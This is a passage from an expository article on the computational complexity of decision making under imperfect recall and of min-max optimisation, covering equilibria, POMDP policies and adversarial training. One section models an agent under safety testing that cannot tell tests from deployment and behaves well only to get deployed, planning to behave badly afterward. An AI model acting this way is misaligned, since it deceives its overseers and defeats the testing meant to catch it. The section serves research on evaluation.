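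If the plan never reaches an information set, all the derivatives there are zero and both conditions hold automatically. For the driver, the derivatives for exiting and continuing are both 8/3, and dividing by the expected number of visits, 5/3, gives the 8/5 calculated above.

Step 1 also explains why C, X is an equilibrium. If the agent chooses L and R with probability 0.05 each, it earns 5 × 0.05² = 0.0125, so C, X is not even a local optimum. But this gain is second order in the probabilities, so it does not appear in the gradient.

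### How hard each standard is to meet

A reduction from 3-SAT shows why finding the best plan is NP-hard. Chance picks one clause of a formula, and the agent is asked for the truth values of the clause's three variables, one at a time. When answering, the agent knows only which variable it is being asked about. It receives a payoff of 1 if its answers satisfy the clause and 0 otherwise. A deterministic plan is therefore an assignment of truth values to the variables, and some plan earns 1 on average exactly when the formula is satisfiable. The problem is hard even without absentmindedness, because the agent never faces the same question twice in one game.

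Nearly optimal plans are just as hard to find here. If each condition has three different variables, random answers earn 7/8 on average. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note in *Imperfect-Recall Games* that, by a theorem of Johan Håstad, it is NP-hard to get within ε of the best value for any constant ε below 1/8. In the Motzkin–Straus problem, by contrast, the allowed error in the hardness result shrinks as the graph grows. Hugo Gimbert, Soumyajit Paul and B. Srivathsan proved in 2020 that deciding exactly whether a forgetful agent can reach a given utility is ∃R-complete.

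Causal equilibria are easier to find. Finding one to exponentially fine precision is CLS-hard, as it is for other KKT points. The 2023 paper places the problem in CLS only if there is a computable λ > 0 such that every plan visits each information set either never or at least λ times on average. The driver always reaches the first exit, so λ = 1 works. Without this condition, small errors can grow. If a plan reaches an information set once in a million games, an error of one millionth in the derivative becomes an error of 1 in the value of an action there. The 2024 paper removes the condition by measuring each gain from the start of the game, which gives rarely visited sets little weight.

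The difficulty of finding an evidential equilibrium depends on the number of actions per information set. With only one information set, an evidential equilibrium is the same as the best plan, so if the number of actions is unlimited, no polynomial-time algorithm can find one to moderate precision unless randomised algorithms can solve every NP problem quickly. If the number of actions is fixed, an algorithm can go through the sets in turn and replace the probabilities at each with the best ones given the rest of the plan, raising utility until no set allows a worthwhile improvement.

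| One agent must find | Moderate precision | Exponentially fine precision |
|---|---|---|
| The best plan | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| An evidential equilibrium, with a fixed number of actions per set | polynomial time | PLS-complete |
| A causal equilibrium | polynomial time | CLS-complete |

Some kinds of forgetting cause no difficulty. In games with *A-loss recall*, the agent forgets nothing except its own past actions and what it could have inferred from them. If its plan is deterministic, it can work out those actions from the plan, so it loses nothing by forgetting them. Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan (2025) note in *Simplifying imperfect recall games* that polynomial-time algorithms solve such games. They also show that reordering actions can turn some other games into games with A-loss recall.

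Even an easy game can have bad equilibria. Suppose an agent chooses left or right twice and forgets its first choice. It gets 100 for going right both times, 1 for going left both times and nothing otherwise. The best plan is obviously to go right twice, but going left twice is both a causal and an evidential equilibrium, and would remain so if the 100 were replaced by any larger number.

### More than one player

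When a game has several players, forgetting can leave it without a Nash equilibrium. In an example from the 2024 paper, a footballer taking a penalty picks a side before the whistle, forgets which one, and picks again just before kicking. The shot works only if the two choices match, and the goalkeeper then has to guess the side. A goal is worth 1 to the footballer and −1 to the goalkeeper.

Whatever the goalkeeper's probabilities, the footballer can score at least half the time by always shooting at the less guarded side. But a goalkeeper who knows the footballer's probabilities can hold the scoring rate to a quarter or less, because a footballer who randomises often picks two different sides. So whatever plans they choose, at least one player could do better by changing plan.

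When players can forget, deciding whether a game has a Nash equilibrium is ∃R-hard in general. Deciding whether an approximate equilibrium exists is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a class that most researchers believe is larger than NP. The same hardness results hold for evidential equilibria. A causal equilibrium always exists, and finding one is PPAD-complete, as is finding a Nash equilibrium when nobody forgets. If both players in the penalty game choose sides at random, the shot scores a quarter of the time, and neither player can do better by changing a single action.

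### Teams and copies

The 2023 and 2024 papers give several reasons why designers might build forgetful agents. Privacy rules may forbid a driving assistant to store information about the driver, or a system may run on many machines that cannot exchange information in time. A forgetful agent is equivalent to a team that has one member for each information set, where the members share a goal but cannot communicate. If the agent is absentminded, several identical copies of a member act at the same information set and must use the same action probabilities.

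Copies can get stuck in a poor local optimum. In the earlier graph, vertices 1, 2 and 3 form a triangle, and a separate edge joins vertices 4 and 5. Two copies each name a vertex and score 1 if an edge joins their vertices. If they choose among the corners of the triangle at random, they score 2/3 on average. If they choose between 4 and 5 at random, they average 1/2, but neither copy can improve on this alone, and no small common change helps either. Two players with different roles could agree to name vertices 1 and 2 and score every time.

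Ghosh and Hollender (2024) prove in *The Complexity of Symmetric Bimatrix Games with Common Payoffs* that, even with only two identical players, finding an equilibrium in which both use the same probabilities is CLS-complete at exponentially fine precision. They show that this amounts to finding a KKT point of a quadratic function over the simplex, which is again easy at moderate precision.

### Agents that cannot tell tests from reality

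An agent under safety testing may also have to act without knowing what it did before. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of benchmarks that includes such problems. In the simplest example, a developer may test an agent in simulation before deploying it. The agent cannot tell a test from reality and doesn't remember earlier tests. Once deployed, it gets a reward of 1 for behaving well and 10 for behaving badly. If it behaves badly in a test, the developer does not deploy it and it gets nothing.

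Suppose the developer runs a first test with probability 4/5 and, if the agent passes, a second with probability 4/5. If the agent behaves well with probability g, its expected utility is

(0.2 + 0.16g + 0.64g²)(10 − 9g),

where the first factor is the chance of deployment. The global maximum is about 2.43, at g ≈ 0.55. The tests therefore make the agent behave well more than half the time, although it prefers not to.

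Always behaving badly (g = 0) gives a payoff of 2 and is a local maximum. Raising g from 0 to 0.01 gains about 0.016 through more frequent deployment but loses 0.018 in payoff after deployment. An agent that starts at g = 0 and improves only in small steps therefore stays there, even though a large enough increase in g would raise its payoff.

The benchmarks contain 61 problems, some with decision trees of millions of nodes. Gurobi, a commercial solver, finished with a guaranteed global optimum on only 28 per cent of them. Projected gradient descent reached a KKT point to high precision on 72 per cent, and *regret matching⁺* did so on 90 per cent. Regret matching⁺ keeps a running total of how much better each action would have done than the current mixture, resets negative totals to zero, and plays each action in proportion to its total.

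In the detailed results, these methods found the global optimum on every problem that Gurobi finished, usually within seconds, but those were the smaller problems. On a random problem with a 42,000-node tree, regret matching⁺ stopped at 0.65, while Gurobi found a plan worth 0.69 before time ran out. Tewolde and colleagues also constructed a problem on which all the local methods reach a KKT point arbitrarily far below the optimum.

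### Policies that see only the current observation

Reinforcement learning models limited information with the *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), in which the agent sees an observation that several states may share instead of the state itself. A *memoryless policy* chooses each action using only the current observation so, like the driver, it must treat states that share an observation in the same way.

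Planning in a POMDP is hard even with perfect memory. The polynomial-time result for perfect memory measures running time relative to the size of the decision tree, which grows exponentially with the number of steps, whereas a POMDP describes the same problem compactly. *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs* (Müller and Montúfar, 2021) recounts that planning with full memory is as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of computer memory if the number of steps is finite, and undecidable in general if it is infinite. Restricting the agent to memoryless policies makes the worst case easier, though still NP-hard.

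Vlassis, Littman and Barber (2011) prove this NP-hardness in *On the Computational Complexity of Stochastic Controller Optimization in POMDPs*, even for an agent that sees nothing. In their construction, the agent repeatedly names a vertex of a graph, using the same probabilities each time. It receives a penalty whenever the new vertex is the same as the last one or adjacent to it. Apart from a constant, the lowest expected penalty is 1/α, where α is the size of the largest independent set, again by the Motzkin–Straus theorem. The problem is easy if the blind agent may not randomise, because it can then only repeat a single action, and an algorithm can try each one.

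*Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete* (2024) shows how to turn any POMDP in which the goal is to reach a target into a blind problem. The best memoryless policies for the two problems reach the target with the same probability.

Expected reward over an infinite number of steps is a ratio of two polynomials in the policy's action probabilities. Müller and Montúfar show that if the policy varies at only one observation, the degree of these polynomials is at most the number of states that can produce that observation. When the agent sees the state, the degree is one, so shifting probability from one action to another changes the reward in only one direction. If two states share an observation, the reward can first fall and then rise.

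DeWeese and Qu (2026) give a small example with two states, left and right, in *Revisiting Policy Gradients for Restricted Policy Classes*. Moving between the states costs 2, staying on the left costs 1 per step, and staying on the right is free. The policy chooses "right" with probability θ, whichever state it is in. With a discount factor of 0.8 and a 60 per cent chance of starting on the left, always choosing right (θ = 1) costs 1.2 in total and always choosing left (θ = 0) costs 5.4, yet θ = 0 is a local minimum.

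If the agent is on the left, staying there forever costs 5. Choosing right once before returning costs 6.8, and choosing it three times in a row costs 5.07. The cost falls below 5 only when the agent chooses right at least four times in a row. But for tiny θ, the probability of four in a row is θ⁴, which has almost no effect on the gradient. The causal equilibrium rests on this reasoning, since it has the agent consider only one departure from its plan at a time. If the policy could depend on the state, gradient descent would first learn to stay on the right, which would then make moving there worthwhile.

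DeWeese and Qu propose a gradient that tests each change over k consecutive steps, and prove that the remaining error shrinks exponentially with k. This is consistent with the NP-hardness results because their method optimises probabilities over complete deterministic policies, and there are 2⁵⁰ of these with two actions and 50 observations.

Visiting every state is enough to remove bad optima in fully observed problems, but not in partially observed ones. *Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL* (2026) describes two cooperating agents, each choosing its action based on its own state. Every joint policy keeps visiting the relevant states, but policy gradient can still settle on the worse of two joint policies. Anderson and Montúfar (2026) show in *The Value Function Semi-Algebraic Set in POMDPs* that partial observability can create isolated local maxima that depend on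 the probabilities of the initial states.

Adding memory can remove such optima. A policy with a fixed amount of memory is equivalent to a memoryless one that can also read from and write to a notepad, so the same theory applies with a larger set of observations and actions.

### Does rationality require the best plan?

Philosophers and cognitive scientists disagree about whether rationality can require a plan that no feasible computation would find. In the 1950s the economist Herbert Simon argued that real agents *satisfice*, meaning they search until they find an option that meets some aspiration level.

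How much work satisficing saves depends on the aspiration level. In the 3-SAT game, an agent that aspires to 7/8 can answer at random. But finding a plan worth 0.9 is NP-hard even if a perfect plan exists, so a satisficer with that aspiration gains nothing over an optimiser. Simon allowed agents to lower their aspirations when the search goes badly. Such an agent can always stop, but it has no guarantee of how close its plan is to the best one.

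The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij argued in 2008 that theories of human thought should attribute to people only functions they could compute with realistic resources. She considers it too strict to require polynomial time. Her alternative allows the running time to grow exponentially with a parameter that is small in practice, as long as it grows only polynomially with the rest of the input.

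For forgetful agents, a natural parameter is m, the total number of actions across all information sets. The 2024 paper gives an algorithm that runs in time polynomial in the size of the tree for any fixed m, but the exponent grows like m², from about 4 for two actions to about 100 for ten. Because the exponent depends on m, the algorithm does not meet van Rooij's criterion.

Her constraint describes how people think. Treating it as a limit on what rationality requires takes a further premise, usually that nobody is required to do what they cannot do.

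A common reply is that a standard for evaluating decisions need not be a procedure for making them. Eugene Bales argued in 1971 that utilitarianism can state what makes an action right without telling people to calculate it. Similarly, a chess move can be a mistake even if no player could have found the better one. For forgetful agents, expected utility ranks the plans, and how to search for a good one is a separate question. The ranking is useful even if the best plan is unknown, because calculating the value of a given plan takes only one pass through the tree. An agent that has found both (C, X) and (R, Y) can tell that the second is better without knowing that a plan worth 5/4 exists.

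Critics can answer that such a standard gives little guidance and classifies almost everyone as irrational. In 1995, Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed a middle position called *bounded optimality*, which judges an agent's program instead of its individual choices. A program is boundedly optimal if no other program on the same machine would achieve higher expected utility, taking computing time into account. This standard never requires an agent to do more than its machine can, although finding the optimal program may be very hard for the designer.

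The 2024 paper ends with the question of whether causal reasoning suits agents with limited computing power better, because its equilibria are easier to find. That ease is a good reason to use a causal equilibrium as a stopping point for a search, but it does not make C, X as good as a plan worth 5/4. An agent with computing time left can restart the search from another point or try changing several actions at once.

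## Training against an opponent

In some training methods, one system adjusts its variables to lower an objective while an opponent adjusts its own to raise it. Gradient descent can reach approximate stationary points with modest computation in ordinary minimisation, but even these can be intractable to find when there is an opponent.

A *min-max problem* has the form

min over x of max over y of f(x, y).

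Game theorists call the minimiser and the maximiser *players*. In *adversarial training*, x is a network's weights and y is a set of small changes to the training inputs, chosen to raise the network's loss. The aim is a network that still works when someone tampers with its inputs. In a *generative adversarial network* (GAN), one network produces artificial images and the other is trained to distinguish them from real ones. Some methods for language models are also games. In 2024 Rémi Munos and co-authors proposed training a model so that a judge prefers its answers to those of any competing model.

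### What counts as a solution

Ideally, the players would reach a pair of values, x and y, from which neither could gain by changing its own variables. Such a pair may not exist. *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis, 2020) illustrates this with f(x, y) = (x − y)², where x and y lie between 0 and 1. If x and y differ, the minimiser gains by moving x to y, and if they are equal, the maximiser gains by moving y away. Deciding whether a given problem has such a pair is NP-hard, even if each player is allowed to fall short of its best response by a constant amount.

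The usual goal is therefore a *min-max stationary point*, where neither player has a feasible first-order improvement. Let u and v be the gradients of f with respect to x and y. The pair (x, y) is ε-stationary if, for all feasible x′ and y′,

u·(x′ − x) ≥ −ε and v·(y′ − y) ≤ ε.

Each player is then at an approximate KKT point of its own problem, with the other player's choice held fixed. If each player's feasible set is closed, bounded and convex, a stationary point exists, by the same fixed-point argument as for KKT points.

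Stationarity is a weak requirement. For example, (x − y)² is stationary wherever x = y, which is also where its value is lowest and so worst for the maximiser, who controls y. At x = y = ½, the maximiser gains only 0.0049 by moving y by 0.07, but 0.25 by moving it by 0.5.

### Why descent–ascent goes round in circles

The natural algorithm is *gradient descent–ascent*, in which x takes a step down the gradient and y takes a step up. For f(x, y) = xy without constraints, the only stationary point is the origin. With step size η, each step gives

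x′ = x − ηy and y′ = y + ηx, so x′² + y′² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²).

With η = 0.1, the squared distance from the solution grows by a factor of 1.01 per step. After 1,000 steps, the pair has circled the origin about 16 times and is about 145 times as far from it as at the start. Smaller steps slow the growth but do not stop it.

In minimisation, each suitably small gradient step lowers the objective by a guaranteed amount, which limits the number of steps. In a min-max problem, the minimiser's step lowers the objective f and the maximiser's step raises it. If f(x, y) = xy, with x minimising and y maximising, f rises where |x| is larger than |y| and falls where it is smaller. With infinitesimal steps, the pair (x, y) circles the origin and returns to its starting point, so no function of x and y can improve throughout the circuit.

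Cycling alone does not make a problem hard. *Optimistic* descent–ascent replaces the current gradient with twice the current gradient minus the previous one. On xy with η = 0.1, after 1,000 steps the distance from the origin is about 0.6 per cent of its starting value. Daskalakis and Panageas report earlier results that the method converges on unconstrained *convex–concave* problems, where f is convex in x and concave in y, and prove that a related method converges on constrained ones.

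### Hardness under joint constraints

Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis proved the first hardness results for min-max stationary points. They allowed *joint constraints*, under which one player's choice limits the other's, for example by requiring x and y to stay close together. Under these constraints, finding an approximate stationary point is PPAD-complete, which makes it as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, even if 1/ε grows only polynomially with the dimension d. They also proved, without any unproved assumption, that an algorithm limited to queries needs exponentially many in d.

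Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints*, gave a simpler proof that shows the role of the joint constraint. Let F be a rule that attaches an arrow to every point, and set

f(x, y) = (x − y)·F(x).

The maximiser moves along the gradient with respect to y, which is −F(x). The joint constraint keeps x close to y, so the minimiser moves in almost the same direction. The two players therefore move together, in the opposite direction to the arrows.

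F can be almost any smooth vector field. For example, the arrows of F(z) = (−z₂, z₁) circle the origin. This F is not the gradient of any function, because following a gradient downhill can never lead back to the start. Finding a point where movement against F stops is PPAD-hard in general, even if F is linear and the points must lie in a cube.

When F is linear, the objective is quadratic in x and linear in y. Such problems are tractable at moderate precision if each player has its own constraints, so the hardness here comes from the joint constraint. But in GANs and adversarial training, the players usually have separate constraints.

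### Hardness under separate constraints

*The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Bernasconi and Castiglioni, February 2026) proves PPAD-hardness when each player may choose any point in its own cube [0,1]ᵈ. Again, 1/ε and the constants that bound f and its slopes grow only polynomially with d. An algorithm that runs in time polynomial in d and 1/ε would therefore imply PPAD = P. Such algorithms exist for finding KKT points in minimisation, which is hard only when the required precision is exponentially fine.

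The obstacle in the proof was that the players have opposite objectives, so a term that rewards one player for staying close also rewards the other for moving away. Bernasconi and Castiglioni therefore encoded information in the distance between x and y.

The proof starts from *Pure-Circuit*, a PPAD-complete problem about logic circuits with feedback, in which each node has the value 0, 1 or undefined. A NOR gate must output 1 if both inputs are 0, and 0 if either input is 1. A PURIFY gate copies a 0 or 1 to two outputs, and if its input is undefined, at least one output must be 0 or 1. Suppose a PURIFY gate copies node a to nodes b and c, and a NOR gate computes a from b and c. Setting a to 0 forces it to be 1, and setting it to 1 forces it to be 0. So in every solution a is undefined, and one of b and c is 0 while the other is undefined.

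In the min-max problem, each player has a block of variables for every node. A node counts as 0 if its two blocks are close together and as 1 if they are far apart.

- When a gate requires a 0, the objective for that node reduces to a multiple of the squared distance between the blocks. One player gains by widening the gap and the other by closing it, so one flees and the other follows in the same direction until both reach the same wall of the cube.
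- When a gate requires a 1, an extra term encodes another PPAD-hard problem, of the linear F type. The blocks either move far apart, as required, or reveal a solution to this second problem.

Every stationary point therefore solves one of two hard problems, much as in the labyrinth construction for KKT points.

Each node also feeds other gates, which adds an unknown multiple Δ of the squared distance. Bernasconi and Castiglioni make n copies of each block and give copy i its own multiple Mᵢ, with the Mᵢ spread evenly over a wide range. Mᵢ almost cancels Δ in enough copies to register a 1. This works because Δ grows only like log n at a stationary point, while the range of the Mᵢ grows like n.

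### An unconditional bound on queries

The February result leaves open whether an algorithm with unlimited computing time could manage with few queries. In *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* (May 2026), Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues proved that it could not. They added gates that look up their output in a hidden table, so an algorithm can learn an entry only by querying it. On the cube, with 1/ε polynomial in d, every algorithm needs exponentially many queries in the worst case, even if each query also returns higher derivatives up to any fixed order. For minimisation, projected gradient descent finds an approximate KKT point with on the order of 1/ε² queries, whatever the dimension.

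The proof does not cover a fixed tolerance ε, so it does not rule out, for example, an algorithm that needs about d^(1/ε) queries. With d = 100, such an algorithm would need about 10,000 queries for ε = ½ and about 10²⁰ for ε = 0.1.

### Quadratic objectives and team games

The hardness does not depend on the elaborate functions used in these proofs. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, June 2026) proves PPAD-hardness for quadratic polynomials over the cube, again with 1/ε polynomial in d. The result holds even if the polynomial contains no squares and each variable appears in at most three terms.

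They first prove the result for polynomials of degree three and then replace each cubic term θ³ with a quadratic one. The replacement is

P = Σ aᵢ(θ − i/m)zᵢ, with aᵢ = 6i/m²,

where the maximiser controls the new variables z₁, …, zₘ. It sets zᵢ to 1 if θ is above i/m and to 0 if θ is below. With m = 10 and θ = 0.55, the first five are 1, so the slope of P in θ is 0.06 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5) = 0.9. The slope of θ³ there is 0.9075. Stationarity depends only on slopes, so P can stand in for θ³.

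Without limits on the variables, the stationary points of a quadratic polynomial would be easy to find, because they are the solutions of a system of linear equations.

*The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2026) independently proved hardness for quadratic objectives in the same month. Both groups also settled the complexity of games between two teams. In these games, teammates share a payoff, as forgetful agents do, and each team loses whatever the other gains. Each member chooses its own probabilities and cannot coordinate with teammates.

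With one player on each side, linear programming finds an exact Nash equilibrium in polynomial time. When a team of two or more faces a single opponent, finding an equilibrium is CLS-complete at exponentially fine precision. With two players on each side, it is PPAD-complete even at moderate precision. The payoff is linear in a single opponent's probabilities, so that side of the problem is concave. With two opponents, the payoff depends on products of their probabilities, so that side is no longer concave.

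### One variable for each player

The hard problems above need many variables. In *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (October 2026), Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues studied the smallest case, in which each player controls one number between 0 and 1. They proved that finding a stationary point is still CLS-hard when the precision ε may be exponentially fine, and that deterministic algorithms need at least on the order of 1/√ε queries, which is 100,000 for ε = 10⁻¹⁰.

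The two-variable problem is easy at moderate precision, because an algorithm can check every point of a fine grid. Its exact difficulty at high precision is unknown, but it is CLS-hard and belongs to PPAD, which most researchers think is a larger class than CLS.

| Date | Feasible set | Precision | Result | Assumption needed for intractability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | joint linear constraints | moderate | PPAD-complete | PPAD ≠ P |
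| 2020 | joint linear constraints | moderate | exponentially many queries | none |
| February 2026 | separate cubes | moderate | PPAD-complete | PPAD ≠ P |
| May 2026 | separate cubes | moderate | exponentially many queries | none |
| June 2026 | separate cubes, quadratic objective | moderate | PPAD-complete | PPAD ≠ P |
| June 2026 | mixed strategies, two players against two | moderate | PPAD-complete | PPAD ≠ P |
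| October 2026 | unit square | exponentially fine | CLS-hard | CLS ≠ P |
| October 2026 | unit square | any small ε | at least about 1/√ε queries, for deterministic algorithms | none |

"Moderate" here means that 1/ε is polynomial in the size of the problem.

### What remains tractable

Convex–concave problems stay easy when the two players have separate constraints. According to the May 2026 paper, an algorithm can find an approximate global solution with a number of queries polynomial in the dimension d and the number of digits of accuracy.

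If f is concave in y but not convex in x, an algorithm can still find a local solution to moderate precision. For any x, it can compute the worst case Φ(x), the maximum of f(x, y) over y, because this maximisation is concave. The problem then becomes minimising Φ, and the value of Φ gives a single measure of progress, which descent–ascent lacks.

Training needs the fewest gradient evaluations when f is strongly concave in y, meaning that it curves downwards at a rate of at least μ > 0 in every direction. With κ = L/μ, the best methods need about √κ/ε² evaluations. Li, Tian and colleagues (2021) proved in *Complexity Lower Bounds for Nonconvex-Strongly-Concave Min-Max Optimization* that this is optimal for deterministic queries, up to logarithmic factors. For κ = 100, training against an opponent therefore takes only about ten times as many evaluations as ordinary minimisation.

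Some problems that are neither convex in x nor concave in y have other helpful structure. If f satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality in y, every stationary y is a global maximum for the given x, so minimising Φ is again feasible. The *Minty condition* requires a solution that the descent–ascent direction never points away from. The origin is such a solution for f(x, y) = xy, because the descent–ascent direction is always perpendicular to the line to the origin.

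In the language-model game, the judge's expected preference is linear in each model's answer probabilities. The game would therefore be convex–concave if training adjusted those probabilities directly. It is nonconvex because training adjusts network weights instead.

Another option is to accept a weaker kind of solution. Kalavasis and colleagues point to tractable solution concepts that resemble correlated equilibria, which are probability distributions over pairs of choices instead of single pairs. On xy, players taking infinitesimal steps trace a circle, and the average of xy over a full turn is zero. The average would also be zero if either player had kept its variable fixed, so neither would have gained by sticking to one value. The drawback for training is that such a solution may consist of many sets of weights instead of one.

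### A fast method under extra assumptions

*Obtaining Game-Stationary Points for Smooth Nonconvex—Nonconcave Minimax Problems via First-Order Methods* (Dong, Yao and Zhang, September 2026) presents a method that does not require concavity in y. It needs only about 1/ε² gradient evaluations, up to a logarithmic factor, which is the rate of gradient descent in ordinary minimisation.

The algorithm minimises f(x, y) + ρG(x, y), where ρ is a large constant. G is the maximiser's largest possible gain from moving y, where the gain is the increase in f minus a penalty proportional to the squared length of the move. G is never negative and is zero exactly where the gradient of f with respect to y is zero. The sum is a single quantity that the algorithm can lower at every step.

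This sum can have stationary points that are not stationary for the original game. Dong and colleagues exclude them with a regularity assumption. Near points where the gradient with respect to y is small, that gradient must change at a definite rate along the moves that define G. This holds if the matrix of second derivatives in y has no zero eigenvalue where the gradient vanishes. They also assume that x and y are unconstrained and that the points where the sum is low lie in a bounded region.

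The 1/ε² rate omits a factor that depends on this rate of change, on ρ and on the size of the region. The factor is constant for any one function but can be very large.

The exponential lower bounds concern functions on a cube, so they do not apply directly to this setting. If someone could translate the hard functions into unconstrained ones that meet the assumptions, with constants that grow only polynomially with d, the method would solve them with polynomially many queries. The May 2026 proof rules this out, so any translation must break an assumption or produce constants that grow faster than polynomially with d.

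The assumptions do not separate easy problems from hard ones either. The function xy violates them because its gradient with respect to y is x, which does not depend on y.

In one experiment, Dong and colleagues used the function

f = −½x² + x(y₁ + 2y₂) + ½y₁² − ½y₂²,

whose only stationary point is the origin. Descent–ascent diverged with all three pairs of step sizes they tried. Their method reached the origin to high accuracy after 14,586 gradient evaluations. Yet the origin is a poor outcome for both players. The minimiser could lower f by moving x in either direction, and the maximiser could raise it by moving y₁.

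### Unstable training in practice

Daskalakis and colleagues write that training against an opponent often oscillates or diverges, and that it passes through poor solutions. Bernasconi and Castiglioni argue that computational hardness is a more fundamental reason for this behaviour than nonconvexity, since nonconvex minimisation is tractable by the same standard. Their result explains why nobody has found a general method with a guarantee like gradient descent's. The query bound rules out such a method outright for algorithms that rely on function values and gradients.

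It is a weaker explanation of why a particular training run fails. Descent–ascent diverges even on xy, one of the easiest min-max problems. In *The Limits of Min-Max Optimization Algorithms*, Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher (2021) showed that many standard methods can converge, with probability close to one, to regions that contain no stationary point. This happens even with two variables, where a grid search over a bounded region would find an approximate stationary point. In such cases the method causes the failure, and a better one may help.

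The hardness proofs also concern functions that encode logic circuits, and they do not show that the losses of real networks behave similarly. They do not cover the tolerances people use, either. In the February 2026 construction, ε shrinks only polynomially as the circuits grow, as the theory requires, but it is below 10⁻⁴² even for the smallest circuits, and no one trains a network to such precision.

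Even reaching a stationary point would not be enough for adversarial training. Developers usually run a few steps of gradient ascent on the input changes before each weight update. This approximates minimising the worst-case loss Φ only if the ascent finds changes close to the most harmful ones. At a stationary point, no slight adjustment to the changes raises the loss to first order, but very different changes might raise it much more. A network that withstands every attack found during training can therefore still fail against a wider search.
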